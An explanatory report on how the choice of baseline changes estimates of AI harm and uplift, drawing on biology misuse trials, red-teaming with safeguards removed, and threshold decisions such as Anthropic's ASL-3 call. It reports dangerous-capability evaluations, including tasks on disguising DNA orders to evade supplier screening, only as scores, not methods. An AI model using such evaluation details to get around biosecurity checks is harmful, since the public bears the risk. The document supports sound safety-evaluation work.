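# How the choice of comparison baseline changes conclusions about AI harms

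## What a baseline is and how it changes a harm estimate

In research on the harms of artificial intelligence (AI), a baseline is the situation, group or quantity that the AI case is compared with. Every estimate of harm has one, whether or not it is stated. A researcher who reports that a chatbot makes fraud easier means easier than some other way of committing it, and an economist who attributes job losses to automation assumes some number of jobs that would exist without it. Changing the baseline can make the estimate larger or smaller, or reverse its sign, even if the AI system and the measurements of it stay the same.

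The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017), in its guidance on economic analysis, defines a baseline as the "best assessment of the world absent the proposed regulation or policy action". That world is a counterfactual, and for AI it is what would have happened if the AI had not been available or had not been used. Researchers cannot observe it directly, because the same person cannot attempt a task for the first time both with and without a chatbot, so they estimate it using a second group of people, a historical rate or a model. Some baselines are not counterfactuals. For example, a trained biologist's test score is a useful comparison for a chatbot's score, but it does not describe what the chatbot's users would have done without the chatbot.

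### Absolute risk, marginal risk and uplift

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, in the definition used by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Absolute risk is the total level, with nothing subtracted. Marginal risk is the part that the AI adds:

marginal risk = risk with the AI − risk under the baseline

*MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defines the same subtraction for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. A positive result means added risk, a negative one means reduced risk, and zero means no change. It measures risk on several dimensions, including safety, fairness, privacy and cost, so a new system can be better than the old one on some and worse on others. One system is dominant only if it is no worse on any selected dimension and strictly better on at least one. If neither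 system is dominant, the two are classed as incomparable.

Subtracting the baseline risk is useful because absolute risk can be hard to quantify. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that this is true of catastrophes, which are rare and depend on context, whereas a comparison can be informative even when both totals are uncertain. The drawback is that the marginal risk can be small even when the absolute risk is large. Chen and colleagues work through a case in which two people score each application an organisation receives, and the organisation considers replacing one of them with an AI system. They assume that the risk from the human pair is tolerable, but concede that organisations rarely measure the risk of such processes. If the AI reviewer adds no risk, the number of bad decisions the humans were already making is still unknown.

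Writers also measure "marginal risk" against different baselines. Bengio and colleagues use a post-AI baseline, defining marginal risk as risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a pre-AI baseline, a world without large language models (the systems behind chatbots). It estimates that world's risk from historical rates, case studies and expert judgement, and counts everything the language models add as marginal. If a new model does roughly what last year's models did, its marginal risk is close to zero under the first definition but may be large under the second.

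Some risks have a baseline of zero. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) separates risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from risks that AI creates, such as a system that escapes human control. A world without AI contains no escaped AI systems, so the marginal risk of an escape equals the absolute risk.

Uplift is the change in what people achieve on a task when they have the AI. Researchers measure it against a control condition, which is the experiment's baseline and defines what participants without the AI under test may and may not use. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such experiments. The interviewees described control groups that had basic internet search, human experts to consult, or other software. One noted that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding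 assistants, so an assistant's effect is "always relative to something". Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that the word "uplift" is slightly misleading, because some of these studies find no improvement.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers give several groups of untrained people a harmful task and count how many complete it. With no help, 4% succeed, compared with 20% using a search engine, 27% using an older chatbot, and 30% using a new chatbot. Trained experts working without AI succeed 60% of the time. The effect the researchers report for the new chatbot depends heavily on which of the other groups they compare it with.

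| Baseline | Rate under the baseline | Rate with the new chatbot | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 4% | 30% | +26 points | 7.5 |
| Search engine | 20% | 30% | +10 points | 1.5 |
| Older chatbot | 27% | 30% | +3 points | 1.1 |
| Experts | 60% | 30% | −30 points | 0.5 |

Every row is correct, so a critic and the developer could describe the chatbot's effect differently without contradicting each other. The critic could write that the chatbot makes people seven and a half times as likely to succeed, and the developer could reply that it adds three percentage points to what anyone could already do.

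The differences between the rows add up to 26 points: 16 from nothing to the search engine, 7 more to the older chatbot, and 3 more to the new one. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor will report a series of small differences, like the 3 points here, which is why Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in marginal risk can accumulate into a substantial rise in overall risk.

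The −30 in the expert row measures the gap in skill between experts and novices with chatbots, not a change in overall safety. Under the sign rule of Chen and colleagues, −30 would mean that the chatbot reduces risk, but that rule works in their setting because the AI replaces a person. Here, novices with chatbots don't replace the experts, who remain as dangerous as before, so any risk from the novices is additional.

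Estimating marginal risk from uplift also requires knowing how many people would try the task, how often completing it leads to harm, and how bad that harm is. If 200 people a year attempt the task with a search engine, 40 succeed. If they all use the new chatbot instead, 60 succeed, an increase of 20. But if another 100 people try because the chatbot is available, 90 succeed, an increase of 50. The experiment would measure the same uplift of 10 percentage points in both cases, because it fixes the number of people who try.

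### Differences and ratios

In the last two columns of the table, the percentage-point difference is the rate with the AI minus the baseline rate, and the risk ratio is the rate with the AI divided by the baseline rate. The two measures can rank harms in opposite orders. Koessler and colleagues point out that if heart attacks and shark attacks each killed 5% more people, heart attacks would cause far more extra deaths. They conclude that anyone setting a limit on marginal risk should state it as an amount, not as a percentage of the baseline.

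Unprovoked shark bites killed nine people worldwide in 2025, according to the Florida Museum's *Global shark bites return to average in 2025*, so a 5% increase would be less than half a death a year. For a cause that kills a million people a year, a 5% increase is 50,000 deaths. A larger relative increase can also mean fewer additional deaths. The Florida Museum's *Unprovoked shark bites plummeted in 2024* gives four deaths for that year. Going from four to nine is a ratio of 2.25, far above the 1.05 of the heart-attack case, but it adds only five deaths.

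Ratios are also sensitive to small changes in a low baseline. If a rerun of the invented experiment found that 2% of unaided people succeed instead of 4%, the ratio would double from 7.5 to 15, while the difference would rise only from 26 to 28 percentage points. If the baseline is zero, the ratio is undefined.

Ratios are still useful. According to *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical researchers, relative effects tend to be more stable across groups with different baseline risks, which makes them easier to apply to a new population. Suppose an analyst applies the search-engine comparison above, 20% against 30%, to a group in which only 2% would succeed with a search engine. Using the same ratio, the analyst would predict that 3% succeed with the chatbot, while using the same difference would give 12%. The original experiment doesn't show which prediction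 is right, so either one rests on an assumption that needs evidence from the new group.

In medicine, the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, recommends giving both absolute and relative effect sizes whenever the outcome is a yes or a no. The absolute effect size is the difference in risk between the groups, not the risk within one group. One of the guideline examples for crossover trials compares two stomach drugs in hospital patients. The ratio of deaths was 1.05 and the difference was 0.93 percentage points, or about nine deaths per thousand patients, with a margin of error that just reached zero. Readers could not have calculated that difference from the ratio alone. Reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found that only 8% to 20% of published trials followed the recommendation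 to report both.

### Kinds of baseline

Work on AI harms draws on a fairly small stock of baselines, and each answers its own question.

| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No technology | What does the AI add to what people can do alone? |
| Search engine | What does it add to information that is already easy to find? |
| Human | How does it compare with people of a stated skill? |
| Earlier or rival AI | What does this model change, given the models that exist? |
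| Another industry | Is the burden large or small beside others that society accepts? |
| Past trend | Has the outcome left the path it was on before AI spread? |

A human baseline is a counterfactual if the AI would take over a person's job. Otherwise, as with the experts above, it is only a standard for comparison. Comparisons with other industries can also serve either purpose. Koessler and colleagues describe how US nuclear regulators considered the risks of coal, the competing way to generate electricity. Someone would probably have burned coal without the reactor, so the comparison helps show what building a reactor changes. Maritime regulators took their standard for how much benefit is needed to outweigh a death from aviation, because aviation has good statistics and an excellent safety record. That comparison is relevant to how much risk people should accept, since the cargo would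 not otherwise have gone by air.

Using a past trend as the baseline has its own risk, because the result depends on which years are chosen. The Florida Museum counted 65 unprovoked shark bites in 2025, which was 38% more than the 47 of the year before but 10% fewer than the ten-year average of 72. Even a large departure from trend does not identify its cause, so anyone who blames AI for a change since 2023 has to rule out everything else that has happened since then.

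### Harm as a comparison

The ordinary idea of harm involves a comparison. Most philosophers start from the counterfactual comparative account, which says that an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) had to specify what "without it" means when they expressed this account mathematically in *Counterfactual harm*.

In an example from Richens and colleagues, Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs that he would have enjoyed. On the simple account, her decision harms him because he would have been better off with the gift, although most people would say that she merely failed to do him a favour. Richens and colleagues instead compare what Alice did with a default action. A private person has no duty to give away golf clubs, so the default is to give nothing. Alice did that, so the harm is zero. If Alice is instead a clerk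 in a golf shop and Bob has paid in advance, the default is to hand over the clubs, and the same omission harms him.

Their measure subtracts the utility a person actually got from the utility she would have had under the default, and counts the result only where it is positive, so gains to some people cannot cancel losses to others. They illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with either treatment, 30 points higher than with none. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, because half of the people it kills would have recovered untreated. A marginal risk is a net figure, like the 30-point gain in survival. An analyst needs a model of how the action produces its effects to identify the people who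 did worse than they would have under the baseline, because outcome rates alone are not enough.

The simple account is harder to accept when the harm would have happened anyway. If Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, Bob loses them either way, so the simple account implies that Alice did him no harm. The legal "but-for" test, which Koessler and colleagues suggest as a minimum for attributing harm to a model, gives the same answer. It would also clear a developer whose model helped with an attack if a rival's model would otherwise have provided the help. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake, when rebels were about to kill everyone in it. The simple account implies that the drone did the refugees no harm, which few people would say.

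Richens and colleagues resolve the golf case by assuming that Eve still does what she actually did, which was not to rob Bob. Compared with a world in which neither woman robs him, Bob has lost his clubs. This assumption doesn't suit every case. If Alice shoots Bob painlessly because Eve is certain to torture him to death, they include what Eve would have done had Alice not shot him, and conclude that Alice did not harm him in the relevant sense. A robbery and a mercy killing can have the same cause-and-effect structure, so a person has to decide which comparison matters.

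Beckers and colleagues compare the outcome with a default level of well-being, and accept that people will disagree about what that level should be. In one of their examples, a hospital uses an AI system to read brain scans. The system is more accurate overall than human readers, but it misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human reader would probably have found. The hospital answers that using the system is the best available policy, and that the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy. The family and the hospital can disagree about whether the patient was harmed even if they agree on every medical fact.

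## What the control group may use in a misuse trial

A misuse trial measures how much an AI system helps people with tasks that someone could use to cause harm. The participants are usually novices, because the worry is mainly that AI could replace years of training. Researchers divide them into two groups, normally at random. The control group can use the internet, and the other group can use the internet and one or more large language models. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and the difference between their results is called the uplift.

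Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) justifies choosing the internet by saying that researchers should compare AI with the "most easily accessible alternative". This doesn't settle which online resources the control group may use. Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their results, and novices can ask experts questions on many websites. If the control group may use these, it will probably do better, and the measured uplift will be smaller.

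Early trials of this kind found little effect. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes two. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement over using the internet alone. The improvement was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. The research institute RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with a language model and those written without one. Trials with 2025 models have found larger effects on some tasks and none on others.

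### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of novices in a physical biology laboratory, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Many of the researchers work at Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. The team recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone on five tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions. Three core tasks together used low-risk materials to model the production of a virus. The researchers gave participants a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions.

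The researchers defined "internet access" for the control group in some detail:

| Resource | Control group |
|---|---|
| Search engines, websites, videos, research databases, online textbooks | Allowed |
| Question-and-answer sites, discussion forums, social media | Reading only, no posting |
| Email, messaging, chat rooms | Blocked |
| Chatbots and AI summaries in search results | Blocked |

The AI group had the same internet access and the same ban on asking people for help, but could also use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Hong and colleagues banned human help to simulate a novice working without outside assistance. A real novice might have a knowledgeable friend or get a good answer by posting a question on a forum. If such help can largely substitute for a chatbot, the uplift for that novice would be smaller than the uplift measured in the trial.

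AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the control group (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The widest gap was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and multiplying), where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, just over the usual limit of 5%. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without, and the corresponding probability was 2.5%. That is below the usual limit but above the 0.5% limit that *Principles and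 Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets for new causal claims.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. For a typical task of this kind, they estimate that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimate an 85.5% probability that AI raises the success rate.

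### How a low control rate cost the trial its power

Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. If those rates were right, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (its power). In a companion survey, biology experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but even those were too high.

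The researchers had assumed that 53% of the control group would succeed at cell culture, and 55% did. The other two core tasks were much harder than expected. On one, 18% of the control group succeeded, compared with an assumed 58.5%, and on the other, 12% succeeded, compared with an assumed 42%. Because the main outcome required success at all three tasks, the low success rates on these two brought it close to zero.

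If AI had multiplied the success rate by the planned ratio of about 2.15, a group of 75 would have had 16 extra successes at the planned control rate. At the observed control rate of 6.6%, it would have had about six extra, or roughly 11 successes with AI against five without. That difference would not have been statistically significant.

Hong and colleagues give their own version of this calculation using odds, the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail. With the control rate they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site concedes in a plain-language summary that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its success rate to 7.8%, above the control group's. The main outcome is some evidence against a very large effect,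 but it can't distinguish a moderate effect from no effect.

Partial progress is a better measure here, because many more people get through the early steps of a task than finish it. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. For each of the four tasks they analysed this way, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. The baseline was the same as for the main outcome, so only the choice of outcome explains why one measure showed no apparent benefit and the other showed a modest one.

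The control group's access to YouTube may also have affected the result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Much laboratory work is easier to learn by watching someone do it, and the control group could watch as many videos as it liked. A control group with only written sources might have fallen further behind.

### The same baseline with written and computer tasks

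A second study, also published in February 2026, used almost the same control condition and found a large effect. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Most of the researchers came from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies training data, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. The control group could search the internet but not use language models, and avoided Google's AI summaries by searching through its "Web" tab.

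Ten of the novices had backgrounds in fields such as English and psychology. They answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with AI and without it so that differences in ability between people would matter less. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience. They worked on longer computer tasks, and each person worked either with AI or without it throughout. The longest task took up to 13 hours.

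The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group. The interval Zhang and colleagues give for this figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Their adjusted accuracy figures are about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, so the risk ratio is about 3.4. An odds ratio is always further from one than the risk ratio for the same data, so reading 4.16 as "four times as likely to be right" somewhat overstates what is still a large effect.

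The baseline cannot explain why this result differs so much from the Active Site trial's, because both control groups could use the internet but not AI. Both AI groups also had models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Safeguards are an unlikely explanation too, because Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, and this should have made AI more useful in the laboratory.

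The tasks and outcomes differ much more. Zhang and colleagues asked for an answer or a piece of code, which a language model can often supply directly. On most of their question sets, the best model working alone outscored the novices using AI, although those novices beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory study, a participant who received a correct explanation still had to do the work by hand, notice when something had gone wrong and repeat the process over days. Hong and colleagues also counted a person as successful only if all three core tasks worked, whereas Zhang and colleagues averaged over many separate questions. The two studies also recruited different kinds of novice, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reasonably concludes from them that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory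 work.

One of the eight sets of tasks in the Scale AI study showed no uplift, where the control group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%. For this set alone, Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key scientific paper. They suspect that AI had less to contribute because participants had to read the right source rather than search for it. If they are right, adding one document to the control condition was enough to remove the effect. The evidence is weak, though, because this set differed from the others in several ways and the researchers accidentally left a section out of its instructions.

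### How the control score limits the ratio

No group can score above 100%, so the largest possible ratio is 100% divided by the control score, and the largest possible difference is 100% minus the control score. The ratio can reach 20 if the control group scores 5%, but only two if it scores 50%. The limits for the results above, and for two from Anthropic, are as follows.

| Task | Control | With AI | Difference | Ratio | Largest possible ratio |
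|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 15 |
| Cell culture (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.5 points | 1.25 | 1.8 |
| All computer tasks, adjusted (Zhang and colleagues) | about 5% | about 17% | +12 points | 3.4 | 20 |
| Computer task with the key paper supplied (Zhang and colleagues) | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.92 | 1.7 |
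| Written plan, Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 25% | 63% | +38 points | 2.53 | 4 |
| Written plan, Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 25% | 42% | +17 points | 1.70 | 4 |

The ratios in the second and third rows are 1.25 and 3.4, but the gain in percentage points is slightly larger in cell culture, where even a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 1.8. The ratios alone are therefore not enough to rank the two effects. This does not reconcile the two studies, because cell culture was AI's best result among the five laboratory tasks, and even the odds ratios are far apart, at about 1.8 and 4.2.

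The limit matters most when a company has set a ratio as a threshold for action. Anthropic reported one such trial in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which describes how it tested the models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of at least 5, or a difference of at least 80 percentage points, would indicate significant additional risk, and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable.

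Because the control group scored 25%, neither of the upper thresholds could be reached. Even if everyone with AI had written a perfect plan, the ratio would have been 4 and the difference 75 points. Both thresholds become attainable only if the control group scores 20% or less. The lower threshold, a ratio of 2.8, was still a usable test. To exceed it, people using Opus 4 would have needed to average more than 70%, and they averaged 63%.

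The ratio also depends on the control score, which Anthropic knew only roughly and reported as 25% plus or minus 13 points. If the control group had scored 12%, Opus 4's 63% would have given a ratio of 5.25, above the threshold for significant risk. At 38%, the ratio would have been about 1.7, well within the acceptable range. Anthropic did not apply the thresholds mechanically. Both models were under the 2.8 limit, and Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not require its next level of protection, known as ASL-3. But it considered Opus 4 close enough to the limit that it could not rule out the need, so it applied the protections as a precaution. Every participant's plan, with or without AI, still contained critical failures.

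A floor or ceiling effect occurs when a control group does so badly or so well that little difference can show. The main outcome of the Active Site trial was close to the floor. A laboratory pilot that Anthropic ran in 2024, with eight people and fairly basic procedures, came closer to the ceiling. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but the internet-only group did surprisingly well on every task, which left little room for AI to improve the results. Anthropic instead took the pilot as a sign that hands-on skill may be less of an obstacle for novices than many had thought.

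Active Site points out that success rates near 50% make differences between groups easier to detect. But if the control group succeeds 50% of the time, the treatment group's success rate can be at most twice as high, so a company with a threshold ratio of 2.8 or 5 would always pass. Stating the threshold as a difference in success rates avoids most of this problem, as long as the control group's rate is low enough for a difference that large to be possible.

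### Trials from the second half of 2026

Amazon used a threshold of that kind in a much larger trial, published in July 2026 as *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues). In the trial, 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. The control group had internet access through a traditional search engine. An improvement counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale's range. On a scale from 0% to 100%, the minimum is ten percentage points, whether the control group averages 5% or 50%.

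The trial used two baselines. Gupta and colleagues compared plans written with the model from the start with plans by people who had only the search engine. Other participants wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second, so the baseline was their own earlier plan. No group spent a second day revising with the search engine alone, so some of the improvement on the second day could have come from the extra time. Gupta and colleagues reduce the risk of attributing that improvement to the model by requiring a metric to pass in both comparisons before they describe the uplift as material.

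Only the radiological plans met that standard. Yet expert reviewers rated between 19% and 69% of the model's instruction as equal to an expert's, depending on which of the four fields it covered. A test of the model's answers alone would have raised concern about all four fields, but the comparison with a search engine raised concern about only one. Amazon added safeguards before release, and when it repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

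In cybersecurity, *Beyond Automation* (2026), from November, describes a trial of penetration testing, in which people attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers sorted 40 participants into matched pairs, then randomly assigned one member of each pair to work with AI and the other without. The AI group could use only one AI assistant, the coding agent Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model. The control group could not use any language model. Matching should make the two groups more alike, since random assignment alone can easily leave one group stronger in a small trial. Because the AI group was restricted to a single agent, the trial measures the contribution of that agent rather than of everything an attacker might combine.

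### When the control group uses AI anyway

Banning AI in the control group helps only if participants obey the ban. Kelly and colleagues list contamination, the control group's unsanctioned use of models, among the main threats to a trial's conclusions. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed by Paskov and colleagues contrasted this problem with drug trials, where people who don't receive the drug are "probably not going to be able to acquire it". But chatbots are available free online. The interviewees also described spillover, in which people with AI pass on what they have learned to people without it.

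Contamination makes AI look less useful than it is. In the invented experiment, 20% of people succeed with a search engine and 30% with a new chatbot. If a quarter of the control group secretly use the chatbot and benefit as much as everyone else, the control rate rises to 22.5%. The difference falls from 10 points to 7.5, and the ratio from 1.5 to 1.33. In a safety test, underestimating the effect is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it can make a harmful model look harmless.

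The practitioners suggested monitoring the control group and excluding anyone who breaks the rules, lending people laptops that block AI sites, or keeping the groups apart. They also suggested an amnesty after the trial, so that people can admit to having used AI without losing their pay or facing another penalty, and researchers can leave out their data. Several interviewees put more weight on giving people a reason to comply than on catching those who don't.

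Hong and colleagues used restricted laptops, blocked AI services on the devices and the network, and had the two groups work in separate spaces. In exit surveys, four of the 76 people in the control group said they had used AI, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Leaving them out did not change any conclusion. People may under-report cheating, but AI use in the control group would have had to be far more common than reported to hide a large effect.

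Zhang and colleagues had less control, because they logged every use of a language model on their own platform but could not rule out that people used one elsewhere. They argue that most of those doing the written tasks had little reason to cheat, since they worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Some participants found questions from two public test sets posted in full online, which a control group could do without any AI. Zhang and colleagues measured a large uplift, and hidden AI use in the control group would mean that the true effect was even larger.

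Even when people in the control group follow the rules, they know which group they are in, because a chatbot, unlike a drug, has no convincing placebo. They may become discouraged or work harder to compensate. In the Active Site trial, the control group became more convinced over the weeks that AI would have helped them, while the people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping. Measures of frustration and effort were similar in the two groups, which suggests that the control group had not given up.

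### Whether an internet without AI is still a real alternative

Researchers now have to impose restrictions to keep an internet-only control group from using AI. Hong and colleagues used firewalls, and Zhang and colleagues told participants which search tab to use. Outside a trial, few people looking for help with a difficult task would accept such restrictions. If a developer withheld a new model, these people would probably use another one, so an internet-only control group does not show what would happen without that release. A control group with access to an older chatbot would come closer to showing this.

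The 16 people Paskov and colleagues interviewed saw the choice of control condition as a central difficulty. People use a language model alongside search engines, specialist software and colleagues, rather than in place of one earlier tool, and more of those tools now contain AI. The interviewees did not settle on one correct control condition, but thought the choice should depend on the decision the trial is meant to inform. They proposed that researchers state which technology or way of working the AI displaces. For common settings, they suggested standard bundles of permitted tools, so that different trials could use the same control condition. Most of the interviewees worked in the United States and only one worked at an AI company, so developers may see the matter differently.

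There is still a good case for keeping the artificial control. It shows how much AI as a whole has changed what an untrained person can do, which policymakers do ask about. It also gives later trials a fixed point of comparison. Active Site describes its results as a snapshot of mid-2025 and intends to repeat the method as models improve. A fixed control reduces the risk of missing small increases that add up from one model to the next, a risk one interviewee described with the phrase "boiling frog".

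However, the control condition is less fixed than it appears. Blocking chatbots does not remove the pages that people have written with them, and a participant in 2027 may know things they learned from a chatbot the year before. The interviewee who spoke of the boiling frog also doubted that the same people would perform the same way six months later, because they would have become more familiar with language models. A rise in uplift between two trials could therefore come from better models or from people who are better at using them. A change in the control group's score would suggest that the baseline had moved.

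Researchers could run both comparisons at once, with one group using no AI, one an older model and one the new model, but they would need many participants. Splitting the Active Site trial's 153 participants three ways would leave 51 in each group, and at a success rate of 6.6%, only three or four people in the control group would complete the core tasks.

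## Comparing AI with human experts

The trials described so far compare novices with AI to novices without it. Many other studies use trained experts as the baseline. A claim that AI has reached expert level can be about any of three questions, and researchers need to compare different groups to answer each one.

| Question | With AI | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model beat experts? | The model working alone | Experts without AI |
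| Does the model bring novices up to expert level? | Novices with the model | Experts without AI |
| Do experts gain from the model? | Experts with the model | Similar experts without it |

Only the comparison in the bottom row measures uplift, because access to AI is the only intended difference between the groups.

Even on a single test, a comparison with experts can give different results depending on whether the model works alone or assists a novice. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers standard laboratory methods, Zhang and colleagues report that a model working alone scored 49.2%, experts scored 32.5%, and novices who could consult several leading models scored 25.3%.

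### Novices with AI against experts

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI outscored experts on three tests. The table shows two of those tests and the molecular biology test, on which experts still scored higher.

| Test | Novices with AI | Experts | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 27.7% | 22.2% | +5.5 points | 1.25 |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 31.0% | +10.3 points | 1.33 |
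| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 32.5% | −7.2 points | 0.78 |

Novices without AI scored 5.1% on the virology test and 10.4% on the human pathogens test. With these scores as the baseline, the ratios are 5.4 and 4.0 instead of 1.25 and 1.33.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that novices with AI often scored below the best model alone partly because they trusted the models too little. Of the novices, 83% tried to check what a model had told them, and about half were unsure which model to believe. Greater deference to the models was associated with higher scores. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone, so human involvement sometimes helped.

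The experts had less time than the novices. They had 15 to 30 minutes a question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues. According to the appendix, novices had up to 1.5 hours a question on all three tests in the table, which is three to six times as long. If experts would have done better with more time, the human baseline is too low and the comparison overstates how well the novices did relative to experts. The novices would lose their lead if extra time raised the experts' score by a quarter on the virology test, or by a third on the human pathogens test. On the molecular biology test, where the experts already led, a higher expert score would widen the gap.

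The scores of novices without AI barely changed with extra time. Experts might have used it better, because they know what to look for. Zhang and colleagues could partly check the effect of the time difference with data they already have, since every novice submitted a best guess every 30 minutes. Comparing the experts with the novices' first guesses would remove most of the difference in time. The scores of novices with AI rose over time on the human pathogens test, so their lead over the experts on that test would probably shrink.

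The ban on consulting colleagues may also have lowered the experts' scores. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally ask someone else in the laboratory, whereas the novices could ask several models the same question.

### What has happened since the 2025 virology result

A widely repeated claim about models and experts comes from the Virology Capabilities Test, the virology test in the table, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the leading model in 2025 scored 43.8%, compared with 22.1% for virologists answering questions in their own areas. That model outperformed 94% of the virologists.

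Newer models have scored higher. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, beating every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had also beaten them all earlier. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for a later OpenAI model, and Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026.

The best score has therefore risen by about 14 points since the 2025 result, but the share of experts beaten could rise only from 94% to 100%. Once a model has beaten every expert in the sample, that percentage can't show improvement. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes a similar problem with most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, where models quickly outscored the experts and approached the maximum score.

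The percentage also depends on how many of the test's questions each expert answered. SecureBio notes that experts often answer only some of them. On a different test, World Class Bio, the only expert GPT-5.5 failed to beat had answered just two questions.

### Longer tasks for experts

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gives people and AI agents three tasks that combine biology and programming: designing DNA fragments that fit together, disguising a DNA sequence to evade the checks that suppliers run on orders, and writing a program for a laboratory robot. Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience and gave them up to five hours per task. The biologists were not allowed to use AI, and Liu and colleagues enforced the ban by taking screenshots and comparing submissions with AI-generated answers.

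The experts averaged 33%, 22% and 20% on the three tasks, with nine to 13 people attempting each. Liu and colleagues report that all eight models beat the median expert on every task. However, three models refused every attempt at the screening task, so the evidence there comes mainly from the others. The models did best on the fragment and robot tasks, which have published methods, and got some perfect scores there. They did worst on the screening task, which has no published method.

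The experts may have run out of time. They spent 175 hours on 34 scored submissions and two incomplete ones, an average of almost five hours each. Some of their mistakes were in programming rather than biology. A biologist in a real team could ask a programmer for help, so the low scores partly reflect having to do both jobs alone.

### What to report about a human baseline

Wei and colleagues (2025) wrote a checklist for studies like these, *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. Its main subjects include sampling, pay, tools, time and instructions, and the biology tests show why each matters.

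| Item | What readers need to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who took part, how many, and how researchers checked their skill | Nine to 13 experts a task (Liu and colleagues) |
| Pay | How much, and what the payment rewards | $200 for each finished task (Liu and colleagues) |
| Tools | What people and models could each use | Internet, but no AI or colleagues, for experts (Zhang and colleagues) |
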